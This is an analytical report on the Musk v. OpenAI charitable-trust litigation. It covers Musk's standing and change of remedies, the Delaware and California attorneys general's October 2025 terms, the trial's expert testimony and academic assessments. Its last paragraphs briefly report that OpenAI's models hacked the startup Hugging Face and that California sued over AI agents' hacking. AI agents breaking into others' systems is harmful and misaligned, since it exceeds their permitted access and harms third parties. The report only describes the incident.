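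In its 2025 motion, OpenAI argued that the section did not help Musk for two reasons. First, the law only restates existing trust principles, and courts had left its enforcement to the attorney general. Second, the law covers appeals to the public, not requests made within a charity's own membership. Musk had sworn that he was a member of OpenAI until February 2018. He kept paying its rent until 2020, but OpenAI said it had not asked him for anything after he left.

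MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reported that both sides filed briefs on the point during the trial. Musk argued that OpenAI and Altman had solicited him within the meaning of the law and then misused his gifts, and that this entitled him to "vindicate his rights". OpenAI denied that the law created a trust here and asked the judge not to offer the jury this alternative.

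OpenAI's point about membership is awkward for Musk because he presented himself as a founder to explain why he knew the terms of the gifts. The more of an insider he was, the less he looked like a member of the public answering an appeal. But OpenAI's argument would oddly give a founder who supplies the first money less protection than a stranger who answers an advertisement. The verdict on timing did not settle this dispute either.

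### Musk as a competitor

In 2023, Musk launched xAI, a for-profit competitor to OpenAI. His opponents used this to question his motives, argue that competitors should not have standing, claim that his own conduct barred him from relief, and object to what he asked the court to do. These arguments depend on different evidence, but commentary on the case often fails to distinguish them.

Paul Barrett questioned Musk's motive in March 2024, telling Zahn that it was "a little hard" to take the suit seriously from the owner of a rival. Ann Lipton, a corporate law scholar then at Tulane University, called the suit "sour grapes". Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI made the same argument at trial, claiming that Musk was really seeking an advantage for xAI.

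A donor's bad motive does not change whether a charity broke its trust. But motive did matter to Musk's credibility, because much of the evidence that he had attached terms to his gifts was his own testimony. Apart from motive, Lipton also said that Musk's main complaint was that Altman had not run the organization as Musk wanted, and that business law has many reasons for refusing such suits.

Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets gave OpenAI firmer evidence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) recounts that OpenAI turned it down. Musk's offer to buy the assets makes it hard for him to argue that they must stay in a charity. He could reply that a sale at a fair price would at least leave the charity with the money, but that is a weaker principle than the one he was suing on.

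On April 30, 2026, during Musk's cross-examination, his lawyers failed to object to a document and accidentally made it possible to introduce much more evidence about the bid. The judge paused the trial to question them about it, according to Atkins (2026, *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*).

Brakman Reiser warned that a rule letting donors sue would also let rivals use the courts to weaken charities. This is a policy argument, and it would apply even if Musk's motives were pure. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss xAI when she ruled on standing. She read *Holt* as mainly about harassing suits by the general public, and Musk donated years before he became a competitor.

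The danger Brakman Reiser described is smaller if only donors with restricted gifts can sue, because a charity can refuse a gift whose terms it dislikes. Section 5142 adds another safeguard by requiring plaintiffs to notify the attorney general, who may join the case. Neither protection helps much when the donor and the charity disagree years later about whether the gift had any terms.

OpenAI also raised "unclean hands", a defence that lets a court refuse to help a plaintiff who has behaved wrongly in the same matter. Owning a competitor would not normally be enough for this defence, so OpenAI had to point to Musk's conduct. Law360 reported that OpenAI accused him of trying to hire away its staff to build a rival AI business. OpenAI also argued that he had himself done what he was attacking.

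The defence is awkward in a charity case because the public also loses if someone has diverted charitable assets, and it would go on losing if the court dismissed Musk's claim because of his own behaviour. The jury never reached the defence because it answered only two of the questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026).

### The offer to take no money

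In January 2026 Musk told the court what he would seek if he won. OpenAI described this as a single remedy of more than $100 billion, payable to him by the OpenAI nonprofit. The request looked bad because Musk said he was defending a charity, and it came close to what Brakman Reiser had feared from competitors.

On April 7, less than three weeks before the trial, he changed course. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, promised not to seek any remedy that would benefit him personally. Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and others would instead return their gains to the OpenAI charity. He also asked the court to:

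- order OpenAI to keep its founding commitments to safety and open research
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both men as officers of the for-profit
- undo the conversion to a public benefit corporation

Toberoff told the Wall Street Journal that Musk was "not seeking a single dollar for himself". Bloomberg reported that, by the end of the trial, Musk's side was asking for as much as $134 billion for the nonprofit. Ruwitch (2026) put the possible total at up to $150 billion.

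The change counters the charge that Musk was suing to enrich himself directly. It also suits the trust claim better than his original request did. If donors gave money for a charitable purpose and someone diverted it, the natural remedy is to return the money to that purpose rather than pay a donor a profit.

Musk still has an interest as a competitor. His company xAI could gain much if OpenAI lost its chief executive and had to undo its corporate structure. Musk also wanted the court to keep authority over future product releases and fundraising that touched on the founding commitments. Hetzner noted in 2024 that making OpenAI publish its research would serve xAI. None of these orders would pay Musk, but together they could be worth more to his company than damages.

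OpenAI argued that the change also weakened his standing, because the derivative claims had sought money for the nonprofit and the judge had dismissed them. It added that California law lets only a director, a large enough group of members or the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's director. The argument about removal looks strong, but the one about money is less convincing, because a settlor with standing to enforce a trust should be able to ask for the return of its property.

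Musk's damages figures also did not show how much Altman or Brockman should return, because his expert, Paul Wazzan, had calculated the nonprofit's gains and testified that he had not analysed those of any other OpenAI defendant. Atkins (2026) reported in *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears* that, ten days after the new notice, the judge doubted she had the authority to grant what Musk wanted.

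Musk's notice quoted the part of section 5142 that lets a court "otherwise remedy" a breach, but not the limits that follow it. A court may cancel a contract only if doing so is "equitable", or fair, and everyone who signed the contract is a party to the case. It may not cancel the contract if a signatory paid in good faith without knowing of the trust restriction. Those conditions would have made the October 2025 recapitalization hard to undo, since OpenAI had investors who were not in court. The fairness test would also have given the judge a clear basis for considering what xAI stood to gain.

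## Attorneys general as enforcers, and the case for the suit

Charity law prevents most donors from suing because it makes the attorney general responsible for policing charities. For OpenAI, that means Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California. Either could challenge OpenAI's conduct without proving that anyone had made a promise to a donor. Both chose to negotiate with OpenAI over its new structure, and critics disagree about whether they got enough in return for allowing it.

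### Why the law prefers public officials

A charity's beneficiaries often cannot defend their interests in court, because there are too many of them or nobody can say exactly who they are. OpenAI is an extreme case, since the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies its beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* says that letting any member of the public sue would cause chaos. Attorneys general Jennings and Bonta, by contrast, are elected, and neither owns a competing AI company.

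In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Emergency pod*, the UCLA nonprofit-law expert Rose Chan Loui gave another reason to prefer attorneys general as enforcers. She said there was "really no question" that OpenAI held assets in charitable trust in California. In her view, OpenAI's commitments to the public had created that trust, whatever Musk expected when he donated. An attorney general could therefore rely on the purposes in OpenAI's certificate, whereas Musk had to prove that he had attached terms to his gifts.

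### Delaware's review and California's refusals

Jennings began her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert. On December 29 she told the federal court about the review, according to Business Standard. In her filing, she asserted her authority to check that the plan fitted OpenAI's charitable purpose and that its directors had met their duties, but took no position on whether they had. Musk welcomed the investigation but said it came too late and could not protect the plaintiffs' interests, as Mealey's reported in *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). He was right that Jennings would not protect him, because her job was to represent the public.

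Musk tried harder to involve California. In November 2024 he named Bonta as an "involuntary plaintiff", and Bonta asked to be removed from the case. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, also applied to become relators. Chan Loui said California rarely allows this. The examples she had seen were mostly disputes over who held a public office, and she had not really seen it used for a charity.

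Bonta's office refused the request on April 14, 2025. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that it did not serve the overall public interest of Californians. She added that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets "for his own use", whereas a relator generally "has no personal stake in the relief sought". MLex quoted her letter in *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025).

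Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the February takeover bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. This is only a partial answer, since it implies that Musk would still be willing to buy OpenAI if the structure changed.

Musk's lawyers asked the office to reconsider and told the judge they might otherwise seek review in state court (MLex, *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice*, 2025). In June, Noble replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that she was answering only as a courtesy (MLex, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025).

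Noble's reasons were about whether Musk was fit to represent the public, and they did not clear OpenAI. Her point about his personal stake weakened a year later, when he promised to take no money from the case. But he still owned a rival, and by then California had made its own agreement with OpenAI.

### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business and given the nonprofit a stake in it instead. Delaware credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for the new plan of May 2025, which kept the nonprofit in control. The officials had considerable leverage because even a delay could be expensive. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut its $30 billion pledge by $10 billion if OpenAI did not convert by the end of 2025.

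Musk's lawsuit may have helped too. Judge Gonzalez Rogers expressed concern about the conversion in her March 2025 order, and Chan Loui found it plausible that she was trying to prompt the attorneys general to act. The timing fits, but it does not show how much of the change was due to the lawsuit.

Jennings's office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to study the deal. She announced on October 28, 2025 that she would not object. Bonta's office had reached its own agreement the day before, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). The two states obtained many of the same commitments:

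- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the head of that committee, must not sit on the company's board.

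California also required 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. The attorney general may hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but no veto over the change.

The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares, which its board may one day give up, and on directors who mostly serve on both boards. The memorandum requires these directors to take yearly training on their duties from the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) described the nonprofit as "nominally in control" and reported that experts and advocates were worried about misuse of charitable tax exemptions.

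A year later, the *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". In September 2026 the nonprofit had appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director without a seat on the company's board. The other nine of its 11 directors serve on both boards.

Bonta defended his work in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). He said a "robust investigation" lasting a year and a half had won concessions to protect the charitable assets and put safety first. He also cited OpenAI's promise to stay in California. That promise helps the state's economy but does little for a charity meant to benefit humanity, and it suggests that an attorney general can have interests besides the charity's.

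Toberoff said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). "Hastily" seems inaccurate, since the two investigations each took more than a year. But he was right that the deal did not settle Musk's claims. The memorandum says it does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation, and neither state announced a finding on whether OpenAI had broken its obligations in earlier years.

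For similar reasons, Gonzalez Rogers kept the states' decisions from the jury. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she let OpenAI's witnesses say that the company had negotiated with the attorneys general, but not what the outcome was. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined anyone about the deal.

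### The argument that officials do too little

Brakman Reiser thought Musk was the wrong person to bring the suit, but she also feared that underfunded attorneys general would not act. Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* quotes Michael Dorff, who directs a business-law institute at UCLA, making a similar point: "What's unusual is that the AG might actually do something about it."

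If officials lack the staff to sue, rarely appoint relators and can keep donors out of court, a charity's directors may be able to abandon its purpose without anyone stopping them. A wealthy rival at least has the money and motive to sue. A trial also makes executives testify under oath and brings out private documents that a negotiated agreement may leave unseen, such as Brockman's notes, which the public learned of because Musk sued.

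The attorneys general's record counters part of this argument. They had persuaded OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control a year before Musk's case reached a jury, whereas Musk's suit won no remedy. But they did not make OpenAI explain its earlier conduct in open court.

Chan Loui described a way to enforce the charity's purpose without relying on either Musk or a busy attorney general. A court could let a "special interest party" argue for the public, such as a foundation concerned with AI safety. She gave four conditions:

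- The attorney general is not acting, for example because of a lack of money or staff.
- Nobody else would protect the charitable assets.
- The alleged misconduct is serious.
- The remedy would serve the charity's purposes.

Such a party would have avoided the objection that the plaintiff owned a competitor. Chan Loui said that courts seldom use this option, and no such party took part in the trial. The October 2025 agreements also made the first condition harder to meet. A court could not easily have found that the attorneys general were doing nothing, so it would have had to find that their actions were inadequate.

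Dorff thought the original conversion plan was vulnerable whoever challenged it. He said a charity is supposed to change its purpose only when the old one is "defunct", as when the March of Dimes, which raised money to fight polio, took on a new mission after the disease had been nearly eliminated. In his view, OpenAI's purpose of developing safe AI for humanity's benefit was still relevant. The nonprofit's control of a leading AI company was "uniquely well suited" to that purpose, so even a large sum of money would not be equivalent to keeping control.

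Chan Loui thought OpenAI would probably argue that its purpose had not changed, and that it needed more capital to reach advanced AI before less responsible developers did. A judge would find it hard to decide whether racing to build advanced AI serves humanity.

Dorff's objection is strongest against the abandoned plan. The final terms kept the mission and formal control, which is roughly what he argued for. His rule is less useful against a charity that keeps its stated purpose but lets its business partners make the important decisions.

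### Critics who shared Musk's objection

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees, represented by Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file a brief in Musk's case. They argued that ending the nonprofit's control would "fundamentally violate its mission" and create pressure to "cut corners" on safety, as Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur recount in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance*. The former employees said people inside OpenAI had treated its charter as binding. OpenAI published that charter in 2018, after Musk had left the board.

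In a footnote to her May 2025 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. A judge at that stage of a case normally works from the facts in the complaint, so the refusal is not evidence of whether the former employees were right. The jury heard some similar evidence a year later, when Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products.

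The former employees' argument did not depend on Musk being a good plaintiff. The charter was addressed to the public, so OpenAI could have broken its commitments even if it never promised Musk anything. Encode (2024), a youth-led group that campaigns for safe AI, made a similar argument in a brief that the judge did accept. It said OpenAI had made "binding commitments to the public" and that an injunction would protect them.

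Musk's lawyer told Reuters that former employees and a coalition of labour and charitable groups had "joined" Musk in opposing the conversion. That overstates the alliance, because the coalition had asked Attorney General Bonta to enforce the law, using Musk's case as evidence. Public Citizen, a consumer group, also cited claims from a Musk lawsuit to urge Bonta to investigate, in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*.

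### What the experts told the jury

At the trial, each side paid experts to explain how charities normally behave. Musk's expert was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had received between $300,000 and $375,000. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that he had never been an expert witness before.

Schizer based his opinions on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. If those facts were true, he said, OpenAI had not followed normal nonprofit practice. He said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review or fails to give directors complete information. He also criticised Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 recapitalization, saying the nonprofit gave up significant value in each without properly assessing what it received in return.

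One of Microsoft's lawyers asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI could not afford to pursue, given the size of the nonprofit's stake in the business. He replied that it could have had more money if the board had done its job.

OpenAI's main answer came from John Coates of Harvard Law School, who testified that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had sometimes offered no calculations to support his opinions, Piedmont Exedra reported. According to TechYes' *John Coates, OpenAI's expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026), Coates accepted that the nonprofit would own a larger share if it had refused outside investment, but said the business would have been much smaller.

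That is a good reason to accept investment, but it does not show that the nonprofit got a fair price. Schizer needed figures to show how much the nonprofit had lost.

OpenAI also called Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, who found that 92% of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. He said it was not exceptional for a subsidiary to be larger than its parent, and cited the trust that runs a school for poor children and owns the Hershey chocolate company. His figures show that OpenAI's basic structure was ordinary, but they are less relevant to Musk's complaint that OpenAI moved nearly all its staff and technology out of the charity.

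A forensic accountant, Louis Dudney, told the jury that OpenAI had spent all of Musk's donations on its mission. His testimony helped OpenAI answer a donor's claim, but an attorney general could still ask what became of the technology the donations paid for. The jury did not have to decide which expert was right.

### Academic assessments in 2026

Several academics used the case to question whether public officials or private plaintiffs could hold OpenAI to its mission. In January 2026, Ofir and Levine-Schnur argued that a nonprofit cannot effectively control a business under such strong commercial pressure. Their main evidence was that the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after pressure from Microsoft. They thought OpenAI's commitments must have been either genuine and later broken, or a facade from the start. But the founders could also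 have meant what they said in 2015, promised little that was enforceable, and changed their minds when costs rose.

They also described a possible tougher settlement. Public Citizen had wanted OpenAI to pay at least $30 billion to independent charities for giving up nonprofit control. Its precedent was the 1990s conversion of the health insurer Blue Cross of California, which produced more than $3.2 billion for charity. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion after the recapitalization, well above the $30 billion Public Citizen had sought, but the Foundation is not independent of the company in the way Public Citizen wanted.

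In *Musk v. Altman* (2026), an essay for Verfassungsblog, Teodora Groza called Musk "hardly a good trustee for this cause" because of xAI's safety record. Groza also criticised the attorneys general for approving the new structure "subject to minimal requirements". That phrase fairly describes the board membership rules, but it understates the safety committee's power to stop a release.

Groza proposed legal duties that would apply inside AI companies as they make decisions. These could include safety boards with independent experts, observers appointed by regulators, or special shares that give the government a say. California's agreement does a little of this: it gives the attorney general's office regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, but no seat in the boardroom.

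In a University of Western Australia article on the verdict, law professors Ian Murray and Alexandra Andhov concluded that the case showed how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules. The result supports them in one respect, because a case that also mattered to the public ended because of what Musk knew and when. But his failure does not show that public enforcement works better, and they too saw "significant deficiencies" in the structure that the attorneys general had accepted.

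### Whether the trial revealed anything new to the officials

On May 6, 2026, during the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit his agreement. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) summarises their letter. The groups said the trial evidence showed that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they stood to gain personally. They also cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives, which they said raised questions about whether Microsoft had chosen OpenAI's board.

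The coalition asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and for a review of whether its board was independent enough. One member, Orson Aguilar, said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" from Bonta.

If Aguilar is right, Bonta could have grounds to reopen the deal, because his promise not to object was conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts. But the coalition's summary does not identify any specific fact that OpenAI hid from him. The memorandum does not list the documents his office saw, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included Brockman's notes or the text messages. The trial gave the public new evidence, but it is unclear how much of it was new to the officials.

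The request for a valuation has a firmer basis. California's memorandum says the attorney general was relying "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told him, including that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Delaware had its own financial adviser and said it had looked at financial fairness, but its announcement gave no valuation. An independent figure could also help resolve the disagreement between Schizer and Coates.

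Bonta does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. His main defence of the agreement is still his October 2025 statement, which predates the trial. He has since taken a harder line on safety. In September 2026 his office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation that included an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the startup Hugging Face, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

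In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He also accused the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

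Bonta's lawsuit weakens the argument that attorneys general will not take OpenAI to court. It also raises doubts about the October 2025 terms, because the nonprofit's safety committee already had the power to stop a release when the incidents happened. But his accusations concern danger to the public, and even if he proves them, a court could leave open whether OpenAI's leaders diverted charitable assets or whether the nonprofit received a fair share of the business.
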